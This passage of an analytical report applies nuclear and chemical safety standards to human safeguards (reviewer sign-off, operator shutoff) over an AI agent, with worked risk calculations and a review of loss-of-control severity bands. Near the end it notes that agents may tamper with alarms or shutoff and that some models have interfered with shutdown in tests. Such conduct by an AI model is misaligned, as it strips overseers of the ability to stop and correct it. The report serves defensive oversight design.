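Long exposure also changes the comparison between safeguards. If the shutoff has a fault every two years and is tested every 90 days, it is out of order about 6.4% of the time. Its average failure probability rises from 0.1 to about 0.16, and the sign-off then has the higher risk achievement worth. This adjustment is correct only if the original 0.1 described an operator with a working control. If the company got that figure from surprise drills on random days, some drills would have fallen on days when the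 shutoff was out of order, and adding exposure time would count those days twice.

A successful test is harder to define for a person than for a pump. Pressing the button every week tests only the control, which is one of the six steps a rescue needs. An unannounced drill that puts a realistic error on the dashboard tests many more of the steps, but it costs more and may alarm people unnecessarily.

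Unlike broken equipment, a reviewer who misses one command may catch the next, so a momentary lapse belongs in the failure probability. Exposure time suits lasting conditions such as a muted alarm, an unstaffed shift or approvals set to automatic. Other conditions weaken the safeguard without removing it, such as a heavy workload that doubles the reviewer's miss rate from 0.2 to 0.4 for 30 days. The NRC handles degraded equipment by raising its failure probability for the period, and doing the same here gives an extra expected loss of about $33,000.

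Automatic expiry can limit exposure without any testing. Herrmann notes that drivers who switch off an assistance system sometimes forget to switch it back on, and proposes an intervention button that restores the system after a preset time. The server company could similarly make automatic approval end after eight hours, so that a colleague who forgot to turn it off would leave the company exposed for one working day at most.

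### When two failures overlap

Overlapping failures need separate calculations for the time when one safeguard is down and the time when both are. Suppose the shutoff doesn't work for 47 days, and automatic approval disables the sign-off for 14 days, seven of which overlap with the shutoff failure. Then only the shutoff is down for 40 days, only the sign-off is down for seven, and both are down for seven.

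| Period | Length | Extra expected loss per year of exposure | Extra expected loss in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the shutoff is down | 40 days | $1.8 million | $197,000 |
| Both are down | 7 days | $10.6 million | $203,000 |
| Only the sign-off is down | 7 days | $1.6 million | $31,000 |

The week with both safeguards down accounts for nearly half of the $431,000 total. An analyst who assessed the two failures separately would get about $293,000. The NRC splits overlapping failures into periods like these, but whether it combines the failures depends on the purpose. When staff judge how serious a plant owner's mistake was, they combine failures only if the same mistake caused them. When they look for events that could have led to an accident, under a separate programme, they also combine unrelated failures. A company that wants to know its actual risk should follow the second practice,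 because the agent can do the same damage whatever caused the overlap.

The NRC also has a quick way to decide which failures need a full calculation. A plant's operating rules give many pieces of equipment an allowed outage time, which is how long the plant may keep running without them. According to *The Significance Determination Process for Findings At-Power* (2020), a chapter of the NRC's inspection manual, experience has shown that failures shorter than this are generally not significant. Inspectors use three days for important equipment with no such limit, and 24 hours when two separate systems have lost their function.

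An AI company has no comparable experience, but it could calculate a time limit from the losses it is willing to accept. If the server company accepts an extra expected loss of $10,000 per failure, it can run for about two days without the shutoff, but only about eight hours without either safeguard.

### Risk from planned temporary changes

Exposure can also be deliberate. A plant owner might ask to have a person do an automatic device's job for two weeks while engineers repair the device. In NUREG-1764, the NRC judges such requests by integrated risk:

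integrated risk = increase in yearly core damage frequency × length of the change in years.

The result is roughly the extra chance of core damage while the change is in place. A result below 5 × 10⁻⁷ puts the change in Region III, the lowest-risk region, and a result above 5 × 10⁻⁶ puts it in Region I. The boundaries for a large early release of radioactive material are ten times lower. The NRC adapted these boundaries from its existing limits for equipment outages. It treats a change that lasts a year or more as permanent.

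Multiplying by time can make a very dangerous change look harmless. An increase of 10⁻⁵ a year for 18 days gives an integrated risk of about 4.9 × 10⁻⁷, just inside the lowest region. An increase of 10⁻³ a year for four hours gives about 4.6 × 10⁻⁷, which is also in that region, although a permanent increase of that size would be 100 times the level at which the NRC normally refuses a change. NUREG-1764 warns that a strict reading would allow potentially large increases in risk if they are short. It also tells staff to consider whether a temporary change coincides with other equipment being out of service, and to add up the effects of repeated requests.

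The same problem arises with an AI agent. If the server company switches off both human safeguards for four hours of maintenance, the calculated extra expected loss is about $4,800, slightly less than the loss from one day with a dead shutoff. That figure holds only if the agent is as likely to make a serious error in those four hours as at any other time. If the maintenance coincides with a database migration, when the agent makes errors at 50 times its usual rate, the expected loss is about $242,000. A company could avoid this by limiting the risk at any one time as well as the total, and by barring the agent from migrations while the safeguards are off.

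### The time budget of a shutoff

A working shutoff can earn credit in a scenario only if

detection time + decision time + action time < time to harm.

Detection time runs from the start of the error until a person sees a warning. Decision time then lasts until the person chooses to intervene, and action time lasts until the intervention takes effect. The times in the next table are invented. In the weekend case, the slow error starts on a Friday morning and its alarm goes off at 11 p.m., but nobody sees it until 9 a.m. on Monday.

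| | Fast error | Slow error on a weekday | Slow error over a weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 second | 12 hours | 70 hours |
| Decision | 20 seconds | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Action | 5 seconds | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Total | 26 seconds | 15 hours | 73 hours |
| Time to harm | 5 seconds | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Credit for the shutoff | None | Possible | None |

The operator and the control are equally good in both slow cases. If one slow error in ten starts when nobody will read the alarm soon enough, the shutoff's failure probability is at least 0.1 even with a perfect operator, so weekend cover would help more than training.

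The NRC uses a similar test for emergency plans that rely partly on portable equipment. Inspectors treat a function as failed if staff could not carry it out under existing procedures in the time allotted. This can happen even with a spare pump on site, if nobody would notice the first pump's failure early enough to install the spare. Similarly, if an operator presses the off switch and takes ten minutes to realise that the agent is still running, there are ten fewer minutes for a backup such as cancelling the agent's passwords.

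Herrmann argues that people tend to avoid an emergency stop that would cause losses. A drill in which stopping causes no losses may therefore underestimate how long people take to decide in real use.

When a failure can cause harm before anyone can react, an automatic control has to respond instead. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) gives the example of groups of AI systems that interact too quickly for people to intervene, and recommends responses like circuit breakers for accidental losses of control. The person who set the breaker's limits has contributed to safety, but the operator's grade should not include the breaker's effect.

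### Damage before and after the stop

The condition above treats a stop as either in time or too late. Many harms grow steadily, so even a successful stop leaves some damage. Suppose the slow error's $10 million loss builds up evenly over 72 hours. If an operator stops it after 15 hours, the company still loses about $2.1 million.

The slow error gets past the filter and the reviewer 0.2 times a year. If the operator succeeds 90% of the time, the expected yearly loss from this scenario is

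0.2 × (0.9 × $2.08 million + 0.1 × $10 million) = $0.575 million.

The earlier calculation gave $0.2 million because it assumed that a successful stop prevented the whole loss. With gradual damage, the shutoff prevents about $1.4 million a year instead of $1.8 million, so each day it is broken costs proportionally less. Speed also becomes more valuable. An alarm after two hours instead of 12 would save $250,000 a year, while halving the operator's failure probability would save about $79,000, so an analyst who looked only at whether the operator succeeds would choose the less useful improvement.

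Damage can also continue after the agent has stopped. Servers it started keep running and adding to the bill, and a scheduled job may go on deleting files. Action time should therefore end when the harmful process stops, which may be long after the agent does. *The Law of Stop* (2026) found that a stop of some kind occurred in 31.7% of 120 recorded incidents with autonomous AI agents, but raw counts of stopped systems are a weak basis for credit because a stop can come after most of the damage.

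*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes reversal in its definition of interruptibility, alongside pausing, redirecting and stopping an agent. It assigns responsibility for reverting the agent's effects, when necessary, to whoever controls the environment the agent runs in. That may be the company using the agent, the platform provider or both. At the server company, the operator may be able to stop the agent but need the cloud provider's help to cancel a deletion. The time budget should then also include the provider's response time.

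### How hard the harm is to reverse

In the risk calculation, reversibility mostly affects severity. If the server company can restore a deleted database from a backup in four hours, the loss might fall from $1 million to $100,000, which would reduce the yearly risk of the fast scenario from $200,000 to $20,000. If the restoration depends on a person, it may fail, so the analyst should estimate its failure probability separately and keep the severity at $1 million for cases where it fails. Some harms cannot be reversed at all, such as when the agent publishes customer data and people have already seen it.

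In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) tried to classify much larger failures, losses of control over AI, by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence, which is related to how long a failure lasts, is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm, including both further actions by the AI system and any harmful process it has already started. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes as it falls, as opposed to standing the fallen ones up again. Persistence is therefore closer to the time budget than to reversibility, although the definition of the worst band also refers to whether society could ever recover.

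| Band | Description | Boundary | Concrete scenarios in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | From $1.4 billion up to existential catastrophe | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximum and permanent harm, such as human extinction | No agreed figure | 4 |

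Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. The lower boundary on their graph comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion. They adjusted that figure for inflation. They found no numerical definition of an existential catastrophe, so the upper boundary is only illustrative.

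### Whether people can apply the bands consistently

The middle band is so wide that large errors in an estimate often don't change which band an event falls in. In one scenario, an AI security system paralyses US hospitals and ports. Stix and colleagues estimate the cost at between $1.28 trillion and $25.4 trillion, and either figure falls in the middle band. But the band also contains a $3 billion theft and a pandemic that kills at least two billion people. Every loss in the server company example would be a Deviation, including the $10 million one, so that company cannot use the bands to decide which safeguard to improve.

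Persistence also has no independent effect on the graph, because Stix and colleagues found its cost too difficult to calculate separately and used the same economic estimate for both measures. They argue that a harm that is harder to interrupt lasts longer and therefore costs more. This is plausible for blackouts and recessions, but it fails for the fast deletion, which is impossible to interrupt yet costs relatively little. The descriptions also conflict, since the loss is small enough for a Deviation but nobody could contain it in time. An analyst can easily place the deletion by its dollar figure, but may not know where to put it after taking persistence into account.

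The dollar figures depend on choices that another analyst might make differently. Some estimates value a human life at $50,000. At that value, an event that killed 20,000 people and did no other damage would cost $1 billion and count as a Deviation. At $10 million a life, 140 deaths would reach the middle band. The estimates also cover different periods. Most are totals, but the $6.32 billion estimate for a scenario in which an email assistant gradually makes people more anxious is a yearly cost, even though the harm lasts for years. These choices don't change the band of any of the 12 scenarios, but they could easily change it for an event near the $1.4 billion boundary.

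Stix and colleagues say that their boundaries are not exact, and Apollo Research's online summary, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), calls the classification "approximate rather than numerically sharp". The classification is meant to give policymakers a shared vocabulary, and rough bands may be enough for that. However, the bands have not become a standard. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) defines loss of control in a single sentence without using them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels based on signs observed in research, testing or real use. Those levels describe how much evidence of danger there is, so an event could rank high on one scheme and low on the other.

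Nobody appears to have tested whether different people put the same event in the same Apollo band. Studies of similar judgements give reasons for doubt:

- *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) asked three experts to rate AI responses about mental health. For the severity of potential harm, the reliability of a single rater was 0.186 on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 is poor. Averaging the three raters raised it only to 0.406. The experts disagreed most about the responses with the highest stakes, and partly because they followed different clinical approaches, which clearer instructions might not fix.
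- *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) classified 1,331 AI incidents involving children and checked agreement on 150 of them. Raters agreed acceptably on the type of harm but only moderately on how the system had failed and on which cases were the worst.
- *DisaBench* (2026), a study of harms to disabled people, found moderate agreement on severity, from 0.43 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet its four raters put the categories of harm in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. Some raters simply gave higher scores than others.

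In these studies, people rated text or incident reports. The Apollo method starts instead from an economic estimate, which two analysts can at least check and correct. The *DisaBench* result suggests that people may agree more often on which of two failures is worse than on which band each belongs in. A company without reliable loss figures could therefore ask several people to rank its failure scenarios, and record the hours needed to stop and to reverse each one separately.

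## How much credit engineering standards give to human action

The calculations so far used invented failure probabilities, 0.2 for the reviewer and 0.1 for the operator. A company without data on its own staff can look up how much credit the standards in older industries let engineers claim for a person. Most of these figures are based on what experienced engineers agreed was prudent, and few come from counting human failures. A person who doesn't meet a standard's conditions usually gets no credit. The standards cover chemical plants, reactors, weapons, cars and factory machines, so they apply to AI only by analogy.

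### Layers of protection analysis

Chemical engineers use layers of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide whether a failure scenario has enough safeguards. They take one cause and one consequence, estimate how often the cause occurs, and multiply that frequency by the probability of failure on demand of each safeguard that qualifies as an independent protection layer. They compare the result with the highest frequency the company will accept for a harm of that severity. This is the scenario risk calculation, except that severity sets the target instead of being multiplied in. Most of the inputs are powers of ten.

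Analysts usually assign a 0.1 probability of failure to an operator responding to an alarm. *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, a post on the Petro Solutions engineering blog, gives this value provided the alarm is independent of whatever started the scenario. Analysts normally count a safeguard as a layer only if it cuts the risk at least tenfold, so 0.1 is also the highest probability of failure that earns any credit.

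Suppose the server company will accept a $10 million loss from a slow error no more than once in 20 years. Slow errors start ten times a year, the filter misses one in ten, and the operator gets the usual 0.1:

10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 losses a year, or one in ten years.

The arrangement fails the target because the reviewer gets no credit. The reviewer catches four in five of the bad commands that pass the filter, which is a fivefold reduction, but credit requires at least a tenfold reduction. Counting the reviewer would reduce the frequency to 0.02 a year, or one loss in 50 years, which would meet the target. Across both the fast and the slow scenario, this rule raises the calculated loss from $0.4 million to $2 million a year.

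Under the rule, a safeguard that removes 80% of the risk gets no credit. This is easier to justify when the 0.2 miss rate is a guess, because the true rate could easily be 0.5. If the company has measured the reviewer's miss rate with the current agent and screen, it has good reason to use that figure in its own planning, but it could not claim to have followed normal LOPA practice.

### The conditions for a credit of 0.1

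Guidance from Purdue University allows credit for an operator's response only if an alarm prompts it. A changed reading on a display is not enough. Someone trained to respond must always be present where the alarm sounds and have a procedure to follow. The operator must also have about 20 minutes to act before the situation becomes dangerous. Analysts can't count training as a separate layer of protection, since the operator's response already depends on it.

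Independence is the condition analysts can most easily overlook. In a worked example from Process Improvement Institute (2026), a safety consultancy, operators have to switch from one storage tank to another before the first runs low. If they switch too late, liquid stops flowing to a vaporiser. The tanks have a low-level alarm that the plant inspects every year, but the analysts gave it no credit because operators already use the same level indication to decide when to switch, which made the alarm part of the cause. Another alarm uses the level sensors of the plant's automatic safety system and leaves more than 60 minutes to act. The analysts accepted this alarm as a possible human layer, provided the operator responds quickly enough, and recommended describing the response in a trouble-shooting guide.

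Credit also requires testing the whole response, as in the shutoff drills described earlier. An operator has to diagnose the problem and act within the available time.

IEC 61511, the main standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, also limits a plant to claiming a tenfold risk reduction for any layer that runs through its ordinary control system, unless the plant builds that system to the stricter rules for safety equipment. So if the alarm comes through the ordinary system, the plant must assume at least a 0.1 probability of failure, even with an excellent operator. The plant can count at most two such layers in a scenario, or one if a control system fault started it.

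The second edition of the standard (IEC, 2016) describes LOPA in an informative annex, which offers guidance but sets no requirements. Older versions remain easy to find, including the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2008), which reproduces guidelines from the 2003 edition.

Operators can also get too much credit when they are part of several safeguards. In an IEC 61511 diagram reproduced by Purdue University, operator supervision belongs to more than one group of safeguards. If one person watches the controls, answers the alarm and leads the emergency response, an analyst could multiply three factors of 0.1 and claim a thousandfold reduction in risk. The guidance on operator intervention allows credit for the operator only once.

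The conditions are much better supported than the number. Process Improvement Institute (2011) points out that operators almost always have other tasks under way when an alarm sounds, and that nobody can predict what state the rest of the plant will be in. A single figure for every alarm cannot reflect those differences. Stack and Delanoy, in *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, report from Dow Chemical that safety teams often find it hard to tell whether they are giving an operator the right credit. The paper's method examines the activities involved in responding to the alarm. Until an AI company has evidence about its own operators, 0.1 is best treated as the most credit to give them.

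### How the NRC turned human action into a score

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used a more detailed scoring system from 2000. Its *Significance Determination of Reactor Inspection Findings for At-Power Situations* (2000) gave inspectors tables for estimating how serious a problem was when a plant owner's poor practice had left safety equipment broken or degraded. Inspectors could make this first estimate without building a risk model.

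An inspector first chose the accident scenarios in which the broken equipment would have mattered. The inspector rated the likelihood of each scenario based on how often its starting event occurs and on the exposure time, then added up the credits for the protection that remained and read a colour from a matrix. The colours ran from green, for very low significance, through white and yellow to red.

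The inspector could give a credit of 1 for an operator who might restore the broken equipment during the accident, but only if the action met five requirements. NRC's *Technical Basis for At Power Significance Determination Process*, issued in June 2004, lists them:

1. The operator has enough time.
2. Conditions such as heat or radiation don't prevent access, where the operator needs it.
3. Written procedures exist.
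4. The plant trains its operators on those procedures under similar conditions.
5. Any equipment the operator needs is available and ready for use.

An action that missed any requirement received no credit. The list resembles the chemical industry's conditions, but it has no separate item for a clear signal. The NRC did mention a status indicator in its example of a recovery that deserves credit, in which an operator starts a system by hand after its automatic start fails.

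Each credit is the exponent of a failure probability, written as a power of ten, without the minus sign. A credit of 1 means about 10⁻¹, and 3 means about 10⁻³. Adding credits is therefore the same as multiplying probabilities, which makes these scores sounder than the ordinal ones in failure mode and effects analysis. A "train" in the next table is a set of pumps, valves and other parts that can perform a safety function on its own.

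| Remaining protection | Credit | Assumed probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Operator restores the broken equipment | 1 | About 0.1 |
| One train | 2 | About 0.01 |
| Several similar trains | 3 | About 0.001 |
| Two trains of different kinds | 4 | About 0.0001 |
| Other major operator action | 1 | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| Other major operator action | 2 | 0.005 to 0.05 |
| Other major operator action | 3 | 0.0005 to 0.005 |
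| Other major operator action | 4 | 0.00005 to 0.0005 |

The matrix also works by simple addition. In 2000 the likelihood ratings were letters from A to H, but by 2004 the NRC was using the numbers 1 to 8. With numbers, a total of 7 or more is green, 6 is white, 5 is yellow and 4 or less is red.

Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity supply once every 10 to 100 years, and a backup system has been broken for more than 30 days. The likelihood rating is 2. One working train adds 2, and the total of 4 makes the finding red. If an operator could restore the broken system and all five requirements are met, the total rises to 5 and the finding becomes yellow. One of those requirements is a procedure, and without it the total stays at 4 and the finding stays red.

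The colours correspond to increases in core damage frequency. NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), in effect since May 2026, sets green at no more than 10⁻⁶ a year, white at up to 10⁻⁵, yellow at up to 10⁻⁴ and red above that. A total of 5 nominally means 10⁻⁵, on the border between white and yellow. The NRC treated such a scenario as 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ to allow for uncertainty, which makes it yellow.

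The scores and time bands are coarse. An operator who fails 6% of the time and one who fails 45% of the time both get a credit of 1, although the second lets through more than seven times as many accidents. A fault that lasts 31 days gets the same rating as one that lasts a year. Inspectors used the tables only for a first estimate, and a risk analyst had to confirm any result worse than green. An analyst also had to review a finding if three or more scenarios fell just short of the next colour, because several small risks can add up to a larger one.

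Two of the NRC's other rules would be useful for AI. When a safety function needs both equipment and an operator, the weaker of the two determines the credit. If the pumps would get a credit of 3 and the operator 2, the function gets 2. A company that spends heavily on a reliable shutoff switch therefore gains little if the person who must press it fails one time in ten. The NRC also gave no credit to an action with an estimated failure probability of 0.5 or higher.

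The NRC based the operator credits on the plants' own estimates. For each type of action, it collected the failure probabilities in the plants' risk models and took their geometric mean. If three plants estimated 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 for the same action, the mean would be 0.01 and the standard credit would be 2. The plant that estimated 0.001 would also get 2, but the plant that estimated 0.1 would get only 1. This stops a plant from earning extra credit with an optimistic estimate, but averaging would not correct an error shared by all the plants. In 2000 the NRC acknowledged that experts disagreed on which method to use to estimate human error probabilities. By 2004 it had capped operator credit at 3 in all but exceptional cases, because lower failure probabilities were too uncertain.

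Nuclear and chemical engineers both settled on a failure probability of about 0.1 for a basic rescue by an operator. Their agreement is weaker evidence for that figure than it may appear, because both use scales that move in factors of ten, and 0.1 is the first step below certain failure.

In June 2012 the NRC replaced the tables with a computer program called SAPHIRE and a separate risk model for each plant. The NRC's *Technical Basis for the At-Power Significance Determination Process* (2020) explains that the tables had become less accurate as plants changed their equipment, and were difficult to keep up to date. The new models represent individual components rather than whole trains. The NRC still uses the colours. Companies update AI agents far more often than nuclear plants replace pumps, so a fixed table of credits for AI would probably go out of date even faster.

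### Where other standards place human action

Many safety standards rank ways of reducing risk in an order of preference called a hierarchy of controls. In MIL-STD-882E, issued in 2012 and amended in 2023, the first choice is to eliminate the hazard through design. The second is to change the design to reduce the risk, followed by engineered safety devices, then warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. At the server company, removing the agent's permission to delete databases would rank highest. A 48-hour delay on deletions would count as an engineered device, and the operator's alarm would count as a warning device. A memo telling reviewers to be careful would rank lowest.

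MIL-STD-882E also sorts software into five control categories according to how much it can do before anyone or anything else can intervene. The category and the severity of the possible harm together determine an index from 1 to 5. At index 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test the software in depth. At index 5, they don't have to do any safety-specific work.

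| Control category | Relationship between the software and the safeguard | Index for catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | The software acts, and nothing can reliably intervene in time | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | There is time for an independent safeguard to intervene, or the software displays information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Someone or something else must complete the software's command, and there are several independent protections | 2 |
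| 4. Influential | The software informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding an accident doesn't depend on the operator acting | 3 |
| 5. No safety impact | The software has no control over anything hazardous and provides no safety information | 5 |

For catastrophic harm, having an operator who must react immediately doesn't change the index, because categories 1 and 2 both lead to index 1. An approval step can move the software to category 3, but only if there are other independent protections, so a company that relied on one reviewer alone would not qualify.

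Car makers use a different method under ISO 26262 (2018). They rate each hazard by its severity, by how often the relevant driving situation occurs, and by controllability, which is how likely drivers or others on the road are to avoid the harm. Hazards that people can control in general are classed as C0. A hazard is "simply controllable" (C1) if at least 99% of people could avoid the harm, "normally controllable" (C2) if between 90% and 99% could, and "difficult to control or uncontrollable" (C3) if fewer than 90% could.

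These ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level, which runs from A to D, the strictest. For the most severe harm in a common driving situation, C3 leads to level D, C2 to C and C1 to B. A driver who can nearly always avoid the harm (C1) lowers the requirement by two levels but does not remove it. If the same boundaries applied at the server company, the reviewer's 80% success rate would count as C3, which gives no reduction. The operator's 90% would be on the border of C2.

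Manufacturers can test controllability with ordinary drivers. Guidance in ISO 26262 accepts a test in which all 20 drivers succeed as a basic indication of C2. But 20 successes out of 20 show with 95% confidence only that at least about 85% of drivers would succeed. Showing 90% with the same confidence takes 29 successes in a row, and showing 99% takes 299. A company could run 29 realistic drills with its operators, but would struggle to run 299 without the operators learning what to expect.

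Factory machines provide the closest parallel to a manual shutoff. ISO 12100 (2010) tells designers to remove hazards through safe design, then add guards and protective devices, and then warn users about the remaining risk. It classes emergency stops as complementary protective measures, outside all three of those groups. ISO 13850 (2015), the standard for emergency stops, does not allow a designer to use one as a substitute for guards and other safeguards. It also requires that:

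- the stop works at all times and takes priority over every other function;
- one action by a person is enough to trigger it;
- resetting it does not restart the machine.

The last requirement is easy to violate in cloud computing, where supervising software often restarts a crashed or stopped program. An operator could stop the agent and find it running again a minute later. ISO 13850 also distinguishes cutting the power immediately from cutting it after a controlled halt. Operators of an AI agent need a similar choice, because stopping it halfway through a database migration might leave the data in a worse state than letting it finish the current step.

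A designer who followed ISO 12100 would check whether the risk was acceptable without counting the emergency stop. At the server company, the loss without the shutoff is the $2.2 million a year found earlier. If the company cannot accept that amount, it should improve the filter or limit what the agent can do before it relies on the operator.

### Does the power to override remove the need for a safety integrity level?

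Standards for automatic safety systems specify reliability using safety integrity levels (SILs), from 1 to 4. A safety function that responds to occasional demands meets SIL 1 if its probability of failure on demand is between 0.01 and 0.1. For a system that operates continuously, SIL 1 means between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour. In both cases, each higher level is ten times stricter.

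Braband and Schäbe (2020) suggest in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that an assistance system would normally need no safety integrity level (SIL) "if a human can always override the system". If they are right, a company could avoid strict requirements on its AI by giving someone the power to override it.

The claim depends heavily on the word "always". A hospital might have an AI system recommend drug doses around the clock and require a nurse to confirm each one. If the nurse caught every dangerous recommendation, no patient would be harmed, however many the system made. Under LOPA, however, the nurse's assumed failure probability would be 0.1 at best. The hospital could then tolerate ten times as many dangerous recommendations as harmed patients, which leads to the following requirements.

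| Tolerable frequency of harm | Dangerous recommendations allowed | Rate per hour | SIL for the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 years | One in 10 years | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | None |
| Once in 1,000 years | One in 100 years | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| Once in 10,000 years | One in 1,000 years | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |

The claim holds only in the first row. It is reasonable when the harm is moderate and the human check is reliable, but the AI system needs a SIL once the harm is serious enough. If the nurse misses half of the dangerous recommendations, the system needs SIL 1 even in the first row.

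Other standards also limit the credit for human action. In ISO 26262, a serious hazard that 99% of drivers can avoid still leads to level B, and only C0 removes the requirement. Kosmowski (2009) describes safety functions that a technical system and a human operator carry out together, and engineers still have to verify the SIL of those functions. The override may also have to meet part of the requirement. ISO 13850 calls for at least SIL 1, or an equivalent level, for an emergency stop function, so a hospital that relied on a veto would need to show that the veto button works.

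Braband and Schäbe say that someone must carry out a hazard and risk analysis in every case, even if only to show that no SIL is needed. Their suggestion is a reasonable first guess for that analysis. A company that used it to skip the analysis would be assuming that its reviewers never fail.

### Applying the conditions to a sign-off and a shutoff

The chemical and nuclear conditions overlap enough to combine into one checklist. The table applies it to the server company's two human safeguards.

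| Condition | Reviewer's sign-off | Operator's shutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the cause | Fails if the reviewer relies on the agent's own description of the command | Fails if the dashboard shows only what the agent reports |
| Clear signal | Usually fails, because a dangerous request looks like all the others and no alarm sounds | Met if a separate monitor of costs or errors triggers an alarm |
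| Someone present | Met, because the command waits until a reviewer is available | Fails at night and at weekends unless the alarm reaches someone on call |
| Enough time | Met | Fails for the fast error, met for the slow error on a weekday |
| Procedure and training | Met if written rules say which commands to refuse and reviewers practise on examples | Met if the operator has written authority to stop the agent and has practised doing so |
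| Control ready for use | Fails if some accounts can skip approval | Fails if other copies of the agent or its scheduled jobs keep running |
| Tested | Met if the company regularly plants harmless test commands that reviewers should refuse | Met if drills stop a running agent and confirm that its effects have stopped |

The main problem with the sign-off is that nothing alerts the reviewer to a bad command. The figure of 0.1 describes a trained operator who hears an alarm and knows that something is wrong. A reviewer has to find the rare bad command among perhaps hundreds of good ones, which is closer to inspecting products on an assembly line, so a company cannot simply use 0.1 for the sign-off. It could make the sign-off more like an alarm response by having separate software flag the few commands that would delete live data. The reviewer would then get a clear signal, but only for the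 kinds of error that the software can recognise.

When an error is slow and someone is on duty, the shutoff can meet every condition, which would justify a credit of 0.1.

The independence condition needs to be stricter for AI than for a chemical plant because an AI agent, unlike a faulty valve, may interfere with the alarm or the shutoff. An agent with broad permissions may be able to change the records that the operator relies on, and some AI models have interfered with shutdown in tests. The alarm should therefore use information that the agent cannot alter, such as the cloud provider's billing data, and the shutoff should work through an account that the agent cannot access.

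If both people meet the conditions and are independent of each other, the analyst could credit them with a combined hundredfold reduction in the same scenario. The rule against counting one operator twice doesn't automatically apply, because they are different employees. But if both rely on the agent's summary of its work, the analyst should count them as a single layer. The company can then get the other factor of ten from an automatic layer, such as a spending limit that the cloud provider enforces.

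## Estimating how often people fail at the task

A company with no record of how often its operators fail can estimate the rate from the conditions they work in. Nuclear engineers call this human reliability analysis. The analyst breaks a job into steps, gives each step a base error probability, and adjusts it for conditions such as time, stress, training and the quality of the display. The result is a human error probability, the chance that a person fails at a given task under given conditions.

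Analysts at the NRC can use SPAR-H, from 2005, which fits on a worksheet, or IDHEAS-ECA, from 2022, which is more detailed and comes with software. Both were designed to assess people who run reactors, so applying them to a person who supervises an AI agent is again an analogy.

### A full calculation with SPAR-H

SPAR-H divides a task into diagnosis and action. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, from working out what is wrong to deciding to act, and has a base error probability of 0.01. Action has a base error probability of 0.001. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) says the action figure comes from error rates for simple acts such as pressing a button, and advises analysts to include both parts in nearly every case.

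The analyst then multiplies each base by eight factors. A factor above 1 means the condition makes errors more likely. The analyst leaves a factor at 1 unless there is good evidence that the condition matters. Workload counts as a form of stress. Fitness for duty covers fatigue and the difficulty of watching a screen for long periods. Whaley and colleagues note that performance typically drops after about 30 minutes of continuous monitoring.

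The table applies the method to the server company's operator, who hears an alarm during a slow error on a weekday and must decide whether to shut off the agent. The base probabilities and the size of each multiplier come from SPAR-H, but every description of the operator's situation is an assumption.

| Input | Deciding to stop the agent | Carrying out the stop | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base error probability | 0.01 | 0.001 | None (set by SPAR-H) |
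| Available time | × 1 | × 1 | Enough time, but nobody has measured how long the decision takes |
| Stress | × 2 | × 2 | A shutdown will cause a costly outage |
| Complexity | × 1 | × 1 | One agent with one fault |
| Experience and training | × 1 | × 1 | More than six months, with regular drills |
| Procedures | × 5 | × 1 | Vague about when to stop the agent, clear about how |
| Interface | × 1 | × 10 | A clear alarm, but stop controls spread over several screens |
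| Fitness for duty | × 1 | × 1 | A rested operator |
| Work processes | × 1 | × 1 | Ordinary teamwork and supervision |
| Result | 0.1 | 0.02 | |

The operator fails if either part goes wrong, so the combined probability is

0.1 + 0.02 − (0.1 × 0.02) = 0.118.

This is close to the 0.1 that chemical engineers normally assume, but the match is weak evidence because other reasonable assumptions give very different results. The slow error leaves about 60 hours after the alarm. If timed drills showed that the decision takes two hours, the analyst could multiply the diagnosis part by 0.01 for having far more time than necessary, which would lower the total to about 0.021. Whaley and colleagues allow this reduction only when the analyst has estimated the time for diagnosis separately. They also point out that operators at Three Mile Island, the US plant where a reactor partly melted in 1979, had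 many hours and still made mistakes.

Now suppose instead that the operator is new to the job. SPAR-H multiplies the diagnosis part by 10 and the action part by 3, which pushes the diagnosis probability up to 1.0. When a result gets that high, the analyst uses a formula that keeps it below 1:

adjusted probability = base × M ÷ (base × (M − 1) + 1),

where M is the product of the multipliers. With a base of 0.01 and an M of 100, the diagnosis part is about 0.50, and the total is about 0.53. Two judgements, about time and about experience, have moved the estimate from one failure in 48 to more than one in two.

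An analyst can also inflate the estimate by counting the same problem twice. A vague procedure makes the decision more complex and more stressful, but Whaley and colleagues would adjust only the procedures factor unless the complexity or stress had a separate cause. In the example, the stress comes from the cost of the outage, so it counts separately.

### What IDHEAS-ECA adds

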